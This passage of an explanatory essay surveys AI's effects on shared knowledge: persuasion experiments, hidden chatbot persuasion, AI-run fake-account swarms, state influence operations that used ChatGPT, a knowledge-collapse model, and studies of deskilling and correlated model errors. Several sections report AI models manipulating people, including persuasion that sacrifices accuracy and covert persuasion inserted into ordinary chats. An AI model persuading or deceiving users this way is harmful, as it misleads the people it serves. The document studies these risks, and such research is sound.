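Four cases cannot prove a rule, especially when the conditions were chosen after the results were known. The conditions also affect each other. For example, in the 1980s the chemical company DuPont was more willing to look for replacements for CFCs when it expected regulation, and the prospect of replacements made regulation easier to accept. The June withdrawal suggests that having a single decision maker can be enough to produce a fast response, whatever the state of the evidence, which is a reason not to treat speed as a sign of good reasoning.

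Governments have most control over the substitute, because they can prepare one before they know exactly what will go wrong. Mathematicians have known since 1994 that a large quantum computer could break much of the internet's cryptography. The US standards agency NIST began a public search for replacements in 2016 and published the first standards in 2024. The replacements were therefore ready when AI found weaknesses in existing algorithms without a quantum computer. The cryptographer Matthew Green wrote that there could be no better time for AI to become good at breaking codes, because the transition was already under way (quoted in Willison, 2026). This was partly luck, since the new standards happen to rest on different mathematics from the algorithms in which AI found weaknesses. AI may yet find flaws in the replacements too.

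### What speed costs

A government that acts within days has little time to hear objections. The reasons for the withdrawal of Anthropic's models are unpublished, so outsiders cannot tell whether it prevented harm or needlessly cut off users for 19 days. If it prevented harm, other governments could learn from it. Businesses can adapt to strict rules more easily than to rules they cannot predict. Late in June, PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026) described an industry that had counted on a hands-off administration and was now reeling, and said some in it wished for the previous president's style of regulation.

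When a government acts quickly and in secret, careful people can also arrive at the wrong explanation. In the week of the NSA's December advisory, Anthropic published research that slightly weakened confidence in the mathematics behind two of the new standards. On 2 December Otto presented the advisory as following from that research. Three days later Anthropic and OpenAI stated that the weaknesses they had reported were unrelated to the advisory. Someone who had read only Otto's account might have hesitated to adopt the new standards, when the actual news was a reason to adopt them sooner.

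People who had to act mostly had to trust what they were told. In a post that Tsai quotes, Matthew Prince, head of the internet company Cloudflare, wrote "we were briefed on something" and added that he could not yet share all the details. He advised people to assume that the problem affected anything using RSA or elliptic curves, the two main families of older public-key cryptography. The advice was useful, but engineers could not check it or judge which systems to replace first.

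Part of this loss is temporary if those who act fast explain their reasons later. A government could let emergency orders expire after 90 days unless it publishes its reasons or, where publication would be dangerous, shows them to a legislative committee in confidence. In cryptography, researchers who find a flaw usually publish it once the people affected have had time to fix it, so that others can check the work and look for related flaws. Anthropic and OpenAI gave no date for publication.

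## AI persuasion, false content and agreement on facts

In *AI Epistemic Risks* (2026), Yang, Casper and colleagues name three ways AI could make it harder for people to form accurate beliefs together: AI can persuade and manipulate people, people can leave too much of their thinking to it, and feedback loops between people and AI systems can narrow the range of ideas. They add that AI could greatly improve how societies reason, but not by default. The 30 authors include many of the researchers who ran the main experiments on AI persuasion, so their review is well informed but does not independently confirm those experiments.

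### One conversation with a persuasive AI

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest trial, which involved 76,977 adults in the UK. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, chatted for about nine minutes with one of 19 AI models instructed to persuade them, and then rated the statement again. Averaged across versions of the experiment, their final agreement was 9.4 points closer to the AI's position than the control group's. For one model, GPT-4o, between 36% and 42% of the effect remained a month later.

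Giving the models personal information about each listener added less than half a point to their effect, although many people worry about AI that tailors its arguments this way. Telling the models to use facts and evidence added 2.3 points compared with just telling them to be persuasive. In one training method, a second model picked the most promising of at least 12 possible replies at every turn. This raised the effect of a small, freely available model from about six points to nine, as much as a far larger commercial model achieved. A group with little money could therefore build a persuasive AI that no company can switch off.

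This training made the models slightly less accurate. Among the freely available models, it added 2.3 points of persuasion and lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.2 percentage points. Other changes reduced accuracy more. When GPT-4o was told to use facts, only 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% otherwise. A model that makes many claims probably persuades people by their number and also gets more of them wrong. The falsehoods themselves do not seem to persuade people, since a model told to make things up was no more persuasive.

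Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI with people who had cash incentives to persuade.

| Persuader | Shift in agreement (points) |
|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
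| AI | about 13 |

The AI wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in a minute and a half. When the researchers held the AI to the debaters' length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. Participants were poor at noticing false claims. Whether they felt their partner had made things up had almost no correlation (0.05) with the share of the partner's claims that were false.

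Five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. GPT-4o's effect fell by 60% in the first month of the 2025 trial, and an effect that kept shrinking at that rate would be almost gone by then. So most of the effect seems to fade quickly, but a small part may last.

AI can also get people to act. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with 14,779 people, in which a conversation with AI raised the share who signed a real petition by 12.8 and 19.7 percentage points. The factual approach, which changed opinions most, was the least effective at getting signatures. The effect on signing was concentrated among people who already supported the cause, so a government that sees a sudden rise in signatures should not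 assume that public opinion has changed.

### Persuasion in ordinary use

In all these trials, researchers paid people to talk with a persuader. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested what happens when people choose their own topics. They built a chatbot that 3,160 American voters used. For eight weeks, one group's version argued against each user's view of universal basic income (a regular payment to everyone) whenever there was a natural opening in the conversation. The others used an ordinary version, and some of them finished with one openly persuasive conversation about basic income.

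The hidden persuasion shifted opinions by 0.034 standard deviations (plausible range 0 to 0.07), and the single open conversation shifted them by 0.36. On a yes-or-no vote, those shifts would be about 1 and 21 percentage points. The smaller shift could easily be due to chance.

Four in ten users of the persuasive version never saw the chatbot mention basic income, although the researchers had added economic news and suggested topics to create openings. To estimate the effect on those it did reach, Velez and colleagues divided the overall effect by the increase in the share of people who received an argument, which was 51 percentage points:

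0.034 / 0.51 ≈ 0.07.

That is still only a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. Brief remarks make weak arguments, and the median hidden attempt contained 54 words about basic income, compared with 212 in the open conversation.

Part of the tenfold difference probably comes from timing. The researchers measured the open conversation's effect immediately, while many of the hidden arguments were weeks old. If the open conversation's effect fell to 40% of its initial size within a month, as GPT-4o's did, it would be about 0.14, or four times the effect of the hidden arguments.

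Users of the persuasive version rated the chatbot as slightly more biased and were less willing to keep using it, so a company that tried this might lose customers. But Velez and colleagues changed only the chatbot's instructions, and a company could also train its model to persuade. Their experiment is good evidence that discreet remarks by one chatbot do little to persuade people on one issue. It is weaker evidence of what happens when people seek political advice from AI, which is still rare. In one week of September 2026, about 0.5% of American conversations with Claude concerned elections or voting.

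### Faking a crowd

Someone who controls many accounts can influence people by making an opinion look popular. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025), in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, warn of groups of AI-run accounts that keep lasting identities, work towards a shared goal and adapt to people's reactions with little human help. Older fake accounts were often detectable because they posted the same text at the same time, but AI can give each account its own style and habits.

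A few such accounts could reverse an apparent majority. Suppose 1,000 members of a forum each post one comment about a new product, with 600 calling it unsafe and 400 calling it safe. An operator then adds 30 accounts that each post ten comments calling it safe. Readers now see 700 comments calling the product safe and 600 calling it unsafe, although only about 3% of the accounts are fake.

Readers who knew about the 300 fake comments could subtract them, as the reader in the news outlet example did with a shared error. But readers usually don't know how many comments are fake or which side they support. If they ignore all the comments, they lose what the 1,000 real people know. Fake accounts can also "like" posts, which distorts another kind of social information. Groups in the astronaut game tracked the target better when they could see who was succeeding, but only because nobody could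 fake that information.

Schroeder and colleagues present these dangers as possibilities and mention a case that suggests such campaigns have limited influence. During Russia's 2016 campaign on Twitter, 1% of users saw 70% of the content, and researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout. AI could make such a campaign cheaper and faster, but more posts would not necessarily reach more users.

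OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* (October 2026) describes two recent campaigns. In one, Russian operators ran a fake research centre in Latin America, mainly to damage Ukraine's reputation there. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that the operators used ChatGPT to fake leaked documents, and that some of their claims spread far enough to draw official denials. *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that OpenAI put the campaign in Category 5 for impact, the first it has disrupted at that level.

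Much of that reach depended on people. The centre had real employees who produced much of its published research themselves, apparently without knowing whom they were working for. The operators mostly used ChatGPT to write reports to a superior.

The Straits Times' *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (2026) reports that the Iranian campaign used seven invented journalists. Real media outlets published nearly 100 articles under the false names, according to CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed in 'most complex' influence operation* (2026). The campaign's AI-written social media comments, the part of it most like a fake crowd, drew little attention. People directed the false identities in both campaigns, so neither was a swarm as *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026) defines it.

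These cases show that false claims can reach newspapers and governments, but not that they changed many people's opinions. Operators may exaggerate their success when they report to their bosses. OpenAI can observe only people who use its products, so it may miss campaigns that are more automated and run freely available models on their own computers.

### Are the fears overstated?

In *Misinformation Reloaded?* (2023), Felix Simon, Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier argued that common fears about AI-generated misinformation were overblown. They expected an increase in false content to have little effect, because people who want it can already find plenty and most others see little of it. They also expected little effect from more convincing fakes, because simple tricks, such as a real photograph with a false caption, already work well enough. They saw little evidence that using AI to personalise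 false content would make it much more persuasive, and pointed out that it would still have to reach people.

Later experiments support the last argument. Personal information hardly made AI more persuasive in the 2025 trial, and Velez and colleagues found it hard even to expose users to hidden persuasion.

The argument about quality has held up less well. AI can now hold a conversation, which was 41% to 52% more persuasive in the 2025 trial than a message written by the same model. Participants' failure to notice false claims also counts against Mercier's broader view that people are fairly good at deciding what to believe. Simon now regards AI as very persuasive, but argues in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (2026) that turning this ability into real influence may be harder. This narrower claim fits the evidence better.

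False content can do harm even if nobody believes it, because it gives people a reason to doubt what is true. Suppose people see a 10% chance that a minister took a bribe, and then a video of the bribe appears. If such a video would appear in half of the cases where the minister was guilty and in one in a thousand where the minister was innocent, their estimate should rise to 98%. If fakes are so easy to make that a video would appear in one in five of the innocent cases, it should rise only to 22%. The fakes have deceived nobody in this example, but a genuine video has lost most of its value as evidence. Trials that measure only whether people believe a false claim do not detect this harm.

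### Doctorow's objection

In *The actual epistemic crisis*, the writer Cory Doctorow (2026) agrees that AI makes it harder to know what is real, but thinks the underlying damage came earlier. Nobody can personally check the safety of food, medicines, buildings and brakes, so people rely on expert agencies. The public can't judge the science, but can see whether an agency hears all sides, explains its decisions and keeps out people with conflicts of interest. Doctorow argues that companies captured many of these agencies, and that scandals such as the marketing of the opioid OxyContin taught people not to trust them. He calls AI's effect an "opportunistic infection", one that takes hold because the patient is already weak.

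Some fakes are believable because they resemble things that really happen. People fall for a fake video of a celebrity promoting a cryptocurrency partly because real celebrities have done so. Some distrust also seems reasonable. If an agency protects an industry instead of the public, people who stop believing it may become more accurate, though they may then have no better source to turn to.

But AI can persuade people whether or not their institutions are sound. When the researchers compared AI with human persuaders, AI had a clear advantage in 45 of the 49 demographic, political and psychological groups they examined. Doctorow's claim about causes also rests on examples. A stronger test would compare countries that face similar amounts of false content, to see whether that content does less damage where agencies have a good record. If it does, tools that detect fakes will achieve little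 unless governments also make their agencies more trustworthy.

### Using AI to correct false beliefs

A persuasive AI can also argue for the truth. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand asked 2,190 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and their evidence for it. An AI then responded to that evidence over three rounds of conversation. Belief in the theory fell by about 20% on average and was still that low two months later. A professional fact-checker rated 99% of a sample of the AI's claims as true.

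Later trials found similar effects. Velez and colleagues cite a review in which AI dialogues reduced belief in conspiracy theories by an average of 0.45 standard deviations across nine trials. Esther Boissin and colleagues (2025) later found that the method worked even when participants thought they were talking to a person. This suggests that the effect comes from the arguments and not just from a belief that machines are neutral.

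Conversation with AI does not by itself lead people to the truth, since other experiments have used AI to make people believe conspiracy theories. Reach is also a problem, as it is for harmful persuasion. The trials recruited believers and gave them a reason to talk, so it is unclear how many would start such a conversation on their own.

### Helping groups talk

AI can also work with a whole group at once. Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026), in *Position*, point out that citizens' assemblies, in which ordinary people discuss a public question in depth, usually have only 50 to 200 members because they need trained staff and a place to meet. AI could summarise and translate thousands of contributions at little extra cost per person.

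Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested such a mediator in 2024. Members of small groups wrote their opinions, and an AI drafted statements that it predicted the group would support. The members then criticised the winning draft, and the AI revised it. Participants preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and the groups were less divided after the discussion.

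Enríquez and colleagues warn that AI summaries often underrepresent minority opinions, which could make a group look more united than it is. Even real agreement makes a group coherent but not necessarily correct. People may prefer a statement that is wrong, so researchers would have to test groups on questions with known answers to find out whether a mediator helps with facts.

### Corrections written by the crowd

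On the social network X, users write short corrections called Community Notes, and other users rate them. A simple vote would let the larger political side approve whatever it liked, so X looks for notes that people who usually disagree both find helpful. Leaving out some corrections for differences between raters, its model is

rating ≈ helpfulness + rater's viewpoint × note's slant.

Suppose 80 left-wing users, each with a viewpoint of +1, and 20 right-wing users, each with a viewpoint of −1, rate two notes. Every left-wing user and no right-wing user approves of the first note, so it has 80% approval. The second has 70% approval on each side. The model gives the first note a helpfulness of 0.5 and a slant of 0.5, and the second a helpfulness of 0.7 and no slant. The second note therefore ranks higher despite its lower approval. To get a false note rated helpful, fake accounts would have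 to pass as members of both sides, which is harder than outnumbering one side, though AI may make it easier.

Isaac Slaughter and colleagues (2025) estimated that, in ordinary use, people reposted a post 46% less after one of these notes appeared on it. Over the post's whole life, the reduction was only about 12%. Dividing 12 by 46 suggests that about three quarters of the reposts a post would have received without a note came before the note appeared.

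### When a crisis leaves no time

A correction that takes a day may be too late when people are deciding whether to leave a city or empty their bank accounts. *Epistemic Security for Crisis Resilience* (Seger, 2026), a report for the British think tank Demos, examines such situations. Epistemic security is a society's ability to produce, spread and rely on trustworthy information. In September 2025, Demos and a centre at the Alan Turing Institute brought together 30 experts from government, industry and universities. The experts developed four imaginary crises, mapped how citizens, platforms, officials and attackers would affect each other, and looked for points to intervene.

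In one scenario, false claims blame a minority for a chemical attack. In another, corrupted digital records and unverifiable evidence undermine the courts. In a third, a foreign power uses its control of digital infrastructure to cripple essential services. The fourth is a run on British banks. Hostile states spread rumours for months, small but real thefts make official reassurances look like a cover-up, and deepfakes of trusted financial figures add to the panic until one bank needs emergency support. Seger's *Why Crisis Resilience Depends on Epistemic Security* (2026) gives a real precedent from 2019, when false rumours on WhatsApp led customers of Metro Bank to withdraw money although the bank was solvent.

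Correct information may not stop a bank run. A customer who knows a rumour is false still has a reason to withdraw money if others believe it, because enough withdrawals can make a sound bank fail. A reassurance therefore works best when everyone hears it and knows that everyone else has heard it too. This is harder when people get their news from many private chats.

The scenarios show how a crisis could unfold, but not how likely it is. If a scenario needs six steps and each has a 70% chance of following from the last, the whole scenario has only about a 12% chance of happening, even though every step sounds plausible. Seger mentions that earlier exercises of this kind anticipated communication failures during the COVID-19 pandemic. That is encouraging, but to judge the method we would also need to know how many scenarios never came true.

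Seven areas for action came up in all four scenarios:

- local and regional news
- media literacy
- ways to verify where content comes from
- cybersecurity
- management of AI risks
- crisis rules for online platforms
- government preparedness

These are the experts' judgements, and the exercise did not measure how well any of the proposals works. Digital signatures could restore much of the value of a genuine video as evidence, but people might then doubt a genuine recording from a witness whose phone does not sign its videos.

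The 2024 Southport riots are the clearest recent example of why governments should prepare. After a violent attack there, officials were slow to release information, and false stories about the attacker's identity spread before the riots began. Officials can decide before the next attack what they may release in the first hours and who will announce it.

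## Reliance on AI and the stock of public knowledge

People who learn something for their own purposes often add to public knowledge. A programmer who spends an afternoon on a strange bug may post the solution on Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer each other's questions. If an AI system fixes the bug in a minute, the programmer is better off, but nobody posts the solution. *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) presents a mathematical model of this loss. In the model, a community can gradually lose knowledge even when everyone chooses sensibly and gets better advice than before.

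### What people choose

In the model, a good decision requires both general knowledge and knowledge of one's own situation. An investor, for example, needs to understand bonds and to know how soon they will need the money. Everyone in a community shares the same general knowledge. In the simplest version of the model, each kind of knowledge is worthless without the other.

Let X be the precision of general knowledge and Y the precision of what a person knows about their own situation. (Precision is 1 divided by the error variance.) G(X) is the chance that an estimate is close enough to be useful, which is 68% at a precision of 1 and 97% at a precision of 5. Each person chooses how much effort, e, to put into learning. Leaving out some constants, their payoff is

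G(X) × G(Y) − e^α / α, where Y = s + e + A.

Here s is what people know about their own situation anyway, A is the accuracy of the AI's personal advice, and the last term of the payoff is the cost of effort. People keep learning until a little more effort would cost as much as it gains:

e = (G(X) × g(Y))^(1/(α − 1)),

where g(Y) is the gain from slightly more precision. Better AI advice raises Y, and the more people already know about their situation, the less they gain from learning more. AI advice therefore replaces effort. General knowledge encourages effort, because it makes personal knowledge more useful.

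### How the public stock changes

People who study their own situation also produce a little general knowledge, which the community pools. Each contribution is too small to benefit its author noticeably, so nobody makes an effort for its sake. Meanwhile the world changes and old knowledge loses value, as in the earlier examples of a drifting quantity. If L is the general knowledge that everyone's effort adds in one period, and q is the variance of the drift, the next period's stock follows from

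1/X(next) = 1/(X + L) + q.

Suppose q is 0.1 and both X and L are 5. Learning raises the precision to 10, and the drift lowers it back to 5, since 1/10 + 0.1 = 1/5. The stock can stay at this level indefinitely. But if people learn less, the stock shrinks, which makes learning less rewarding, so they learn even less.

Whether this spiral can end at zero depends on the elasticity of effort, 1/(α − 1), which is roughly the percentage by which effort falls when its reward falls by 1%. Acemoglu and colleagues prove that zero is a trap only if this elasticity is above 4. When X is close to zero, keeping it steady takes effort proportional to X². G(X) is then proportional to the square root of X, so people's actual effort is proportional to X raised to half the elasticity. If the elasticity is above 4, actual effort shrinks faster than the effort needed, and the stock falls to zero, an outcome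 called knowledge collapse. If it is below 4, better AI advice still shrinks the stock, but no finite level of accuracy reduces it to zero.

When the stock of public knowledge can collapse to zero, it can also have a high steady state, with a tipping point between the two. A stock that starts above the tipping point settles at the high level, and one that starts below it falls to zero. More accurate AI advice lowers the high level and raises the tipping point until they meet. If the advice becomes any more accurate, the stock falls to zero wherever it starts.

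The following example uses an elasticity of 10, with s = 1 and a community large enough to keep the stock at 5 without AI. Each person's effort adds very little to Y. A decision counts as right if both kinds of knowledge are close enough.

| AI advice cuts the reward for learning by | Right decisions at first | Public stock in the long run | Right decisions in the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (no AI) | 66.5% | 5.00 | 66.5% |
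| 5% | 67.7% | 3.75 | 65.8% |
| 8% | 68.5% | 2.55 | 62.5% |
| 10% | 69.0% | 0 | 0% |

The better the advice, the more people gain at first and the more they lose later. At 8%, the tipping point also rises from 0.85 to 1.9, so a loss of knowledge that the community could once have recovered from may now be permanent. At 10%, the stock of knowledge collapses, but slowly enough that people could miss it. After ten periods the stock is still about 2.3, and the general part of people's decisions is right 87% of the time.

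An elasticity of 10 is extreme, since a 10% smaller reward would then cut effort by 65%. Even 4 is high, given that economists usually estimate that people change their working hours by less than 1% when their pay changes by 1%. People may give up studying a topic more readily than they give up paid work. Acemoglu and colleagues do not estimate the elasticity, because their analysis is purely theoretical, but they note that required training, as in medicine, makes effort less elastic.

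### A moratorium, then a cap

Acemoglu and colleagues propose a two-phase policy. A regulator first blocks AI's personal recommendations, so that people have to learn for themselves and rebuild the public stock. Once the stock is safely above the tipping point, the regulator allows the recommendations again but permanently limits their accuracy, for example by adding random noise. If the stock starts high enough, the first phase is unnecessary. If it is below the tipping point that applies without AI (0.85 in the example), even a permanent ban would not save it.

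The cap would be hard to set because the most beneficial accuracy is close to the accuracy that causes collapse. In a very large community, the first approaches 1/α of the second. Collapse requires an α below 1.25, so the best level is more than 80% of the level that causes collapse. A regulator who aimed for the best level and overshot by 25% would therefore cause collapse. Making advice deliberately worse would also immediately harm people who rely on it, such as patients seeking a diagnosis.

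In the model by Acemoglu and colleagues, better sharing of what people learn always raises welfare and makes collapse less likely, without making anyone's advice worse. A government could therefore start by supporting open archives or paying people to write up what they find. Robbins, in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, objects that everyone in the model learns for private gain, while in real societies many older experts mainly maintain and pass on knowledge that others need. Even a few such experts would keep adding to the stock of public knowledge when everyone else had stopped, so it could not fall to zero. It could still settle at a low level, however. The argument also depends on a continuing supply of experts, and people who never practise as beginners may not become experts later.

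### Can AI maintain the stock?

The assumption that matters most is that AI gives personal advice but adds no general knowledge. Acemoglu and colleagues relax it in an extension in which AI adds a fixed amount, S, in every period:

1/X(next) = 1/(X + L + S) + q.

Even a small contribution from AI can prevent the collapse in the last row of the table. In that example, people added 5 units per period before AI. If AI adds 0.5, the stock settles at about 3.3 instead of zero. If AI adds 5, it can maintain the old stock without any human effort. Better personal advice still lowers the stock in this version, but AI's own discoveries raise it.

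AI has produced new general knowledge, including faster methods for multiplying matrices and solutions to open problems in physics, so the model's assumption that AI contributes none is out of date in some fields. Acemoglu and colleagues expect AI to contribute most where a machine can check the result, as with computer-checked proofs. Where a machine can't check the result, AI systems that learn from AI-written text can repeat their own errors. Finding out whether a new drug works or how a local labour market is changing requires new observations. AI agents may come to collect many of these, which would reduce the threat the model predicts.

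AI's discoveries add to public knowledge only if others can use them. A company can keep a discovery secret, or publish one that experts don't understand. In *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026), most of them at Google DeepMind, expect that AI may also act as an archivist, deciding which knowledge stays easy to find. They warn that human review of such work could disappear, and propose "knowledge sanctuaries" to protect people's ability to manage without AI.

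Some evidence suggests that people already share less. Acemoglu and colleagues cite studies that found less activity on Stack Overflow after ChatGPT appeared, and less reading and writing on Wikipedia in areas where ChatGPT is a good substitute. But these studies measured activity rather than knowledge, and the public lost little if the missing posts were mostly repeated questions.

### Skill and judgment

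Cognitive offloading can be harmless and useful, as when people write shopping lists. It becomes a problem when people hand over tasks they need to practise in order to learn or to notice errors. Yang, Casper and colleagues named this as one of three dangers.

Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, ran three randomised experiments with 1,222 people. In the second, participants worked on fraction problems for about 15 minutes. Some had an AI assistant, which was removed without warning before the last three problems. The AI group solved 71% of those problems, and the others solved 77%. The first experiment found a much larger gap, 57% against 74%, but it had probably removed more weak participants from the comparison group.

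Results seemed to depend on how people used the assistant. Those who said they had mainly asked for answers solved 65% of the final problems, while those who had asked for hints solved 76%, about the same as the comparison group. People chose how to use the assistant, so the gap may partly reflect existing differences between the two groups. The tests also came minutes after the help ended, so some people may have done worse just because they were annoyed at losing it.

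Other trials found similar losses. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) describes one with about a thousand high-school students, in which access to GPT-4 improved practice results by 48% but lowered later exam results by 17%. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) describes another with 52 software developers, in which those who learned a task with AI scored 17% lower on a later test taken without it.

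Tool design can prevent much of this. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) notes that a version of the high-school tutor that guided students step by step largely avoided the harm. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) cites a 968-person trial in which participants improved considerably at responding with empathy when they practised with AI feedback. In *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026), learners whose feedback prompted them to reflect on their own thinking asked for fewer complete answers and did better alone.

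AI can also affect people's judgment of whether they know enough to answer. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, July 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 people. Participants were asked six questions about small details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, and could decline to answer any of them. The researchers chose questions that the AI almost always got wrong.

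In the first two experiments, people without AI declined to answer 36% and 44% of the questions, while people with access to it declined 6% and 3%. When nobody was paid for accuracy, people with access to AI answered about 9% of the questions correctly, compared with 27.5% for people without it, so some must have given up answers they would otherwise have got right. Those with access also rated their certainty at 76 out of 100 on average, compared with 30 for those without.

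In another experiment, some people gained ten cents for each right answer and lost ten for each wrong one, and were reminded of this before every question. Among people with AI, these stakes raised the share of questions they declined to answer from 2% to 8%, still far below the 41% among people without AI. Those with money at stake also asked the AI less often and gave more correct answers. People therefore kept some ability to judge for themselves, but used it less when no money was at stake.

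Declining fewer questions would be sensible with an AI that is usually right, but Marcoccia and colleagues did not test one. Some newer models answered most of the study's questions correctly. The result matters most for questions that AI cannot answer reliably but may still answer fluently. In a group, "I don't know" shows others where evidence is missing. If many people instead confidently repeat the same AI answer, their agreement can hide the lack of evidence.

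### What nobody has measured for long enough

None of these trials shows that people permanently lose skills. Several tested people who were still learning, and most lasted between a few minutes and a semester. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* covers a longer period, using data from a commercial learning platform for the eleven quarters after ChatGPT's release. It found that students spent less time on mathematics problems and learned less from them, but it tracked learning on one platform rather than skills across society.

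*Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* cites a study of colonoscopies by experienced doctors at several medical centres. Before the centres introduced AI, the doctors found precancerous growths in 28.4% of examinations. Afterwards, they found them in 22.4% of the examinations they did without AI. The result is worrying because it concerns trained doctors at work, but the study did not assign AI use at random, and other things may have changed at the same time.

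*The Dynamic Organization of Sustained Human-AI Cognition* (2026) points out that a recent two-wave survey of knowledge workers measured whether they felt their skills had declined, not whether they had. A better study would test the same people every year without AI and compare heavy users with similar people who use it less. It would have to start soon, while there are still enough non-users.

### More alike

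The evidence for homogenisation is better than the evidence for long-term skill loss. De Rooij and Biskjaer (2026), in *Does generative AI make us think alike?*, combined 61 measured effects from 19 studies. People who used AI produced more similar work than people who did not. The average effect was small, at 0.334 standard deviations. If similarity scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen score from the AI group would be higher than one from the other group about 59% of the time, compared with 50% if AI had no effect.

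The effect was stronger when people looked for ideas to solve a specific problem, such as improving public transport, than in open-ended exercises. A few studies suggest that it persists after people stop using AI and that it also occurs in published essays and artworks, but de Rooij and Biskjaer consider both findings tentative, as Dolan (2026) reports in *Real-world evidence shows generative AI is making human creative output more uniform*. They also stress that an individual's work can improve while everyone's work becomes more alike.

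Switching to another chatbot may not help much. Dolan describes an experiment in which Emily Wenger and Yoed Kenett gave 22 chatbots and 102 people the same creativity tests. Each chatbot did about as well as an average person or slightly better, but the chatbots' answers were much more alike than the people's.

Lost variety matters most when only one group has to succeed. If 100 teams each try a different approach with a 2% chance of success, there is an 87% chance that at least one succeeds. If the teams share only 20 approaches, the chance falls to 33%. The measured effect of AI is probably much smaller than this. People can also become more alike because they have all learned something true, which is no cause for concern. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) found that AI advice made people's choices converge, even though the AI tended to tell each person what they wanted to hear.

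### When many voices count as few

As the earlier example of 25 people showed, averaging helps less when errors are correlated. If the errors of every pair of voices have a correlation of ρ, then n voices are worth only

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured an average correlation of 0.39 among nine AI models that judged the same 1,000 items. By this formula, the nine models count as 2.2 independent judges, and even an unlimited number of similar models would count as only 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 items, where independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case.

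Different companies' models make the same errors partly because they learn from much the same text. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of questions with three wrong options each, two models that were both wrong picked the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. More accurate models had more strongly correlated errors, even when they came from different companies. As models improve, they may therefore make fewer errors, but a larger proportion of those errors may be common to all models.

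A group's majority answer can become less accurate even as each member becomes more accurate. Suppose 101 people each answer a yes-or-no question without AI and are right 70% of the time, with independent errors. The majority is then wrong less than once in 10,000 questions. If they all adopt the answer of an AI that is right 95% of the time, the majority is wrong as often as the AI, once in 20 questions. Real people's errors are not independent even without AI, so the actual loss would be smaller.

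In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) looked for this problem in forecasting. The errors of three leading models on 568 questions had an average correlation of 0.77, so together the models were equivalent to only about 1.2 independent forecasters. Spiro cites correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 for people. Spiro did not detect the AI errors spreading to forecasts on Metaculus, a prediction website. But the test compared forecasts from before ChatGPT with forecasts from early 2023, when few people had used it for long. It also had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size it estimated. Metaculus forecasters are unusually skilled, so they may rely on AI less than most people do.

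Combining models can still help if someone knows how their errors differ. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that a majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. But in *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026), a program that learned how to weight several models made better forecasts than any of them alone, though a human prediction market also did better than each individual model. *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*, a theoretical paper by Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, found that replacing specialised local AI systems with a single global one makes learning worse on at least one subject.

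### Writing, calculators and search engines

Earlier technologies raised similar fears. In Plato's *Phaedrus*, Socrates tells of a king who warned that writing would make people forgetful and let them appear wise without being so. Writing probably did reduce how much people memorised, but few would want to give it up. Calculators replaced much arithmetic practice, so schools taught some of it without them.

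Search engines are a closer comparison. *Doom Researching* (Adhikari, 2026) cites experiments showing that when people expected to have access to information later, they remembered where to find it better than the information itself. In other experiments, people who had searched the internet overestimated how much they themselves knew. The confidence that AI gives people is therefore partly an effect that search engines already had, and search engines did not cause knowledge to collapse.

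The model by Acemoglu and colleagues suggests why they did not. Writing and search engines mainly help people share general knowledge, which makes learning more rewarding. An AI that tells people what to do in their own case removes part of the reason to learn. Current AI systems do both, so the comparison with writing is relevant but only partly reassuring.

AI also takes over a wider range of tasks than a calculator, including judging whether an answer is good. A search can turn up sources that disagree, whereas a chatbot usually gives one answer. Textbooks and encyclopedias also spread the same errors to many readers, but readers can compare editions and critics can cite a fixed page. A chatbot's answers are private and vary from user to user, which makes a shared error harder to notice.

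AI also makes it harder for others to notice that someone has lost a skill or never had it. O'Sullivan (2026), in *Intellectual Debt After Generative AI*, observes that a student's essay or an analyst's report used to be evidence that its author understood the subject, much as good writing used to reassure peer reviewers. With AI, a school or an employer can receive better work every year from people who understand less.

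## From failing collective reasoning to existential catastrophe

A society can be late to recognise dangers for centuries and survive. The claim that such lateness could now end in an existential catastrophe rests on four premises:

1. Some technologies can do harm from which humanity would never recover.
2. To prevent that harm, people with the power to act have to recognise the danger in time.
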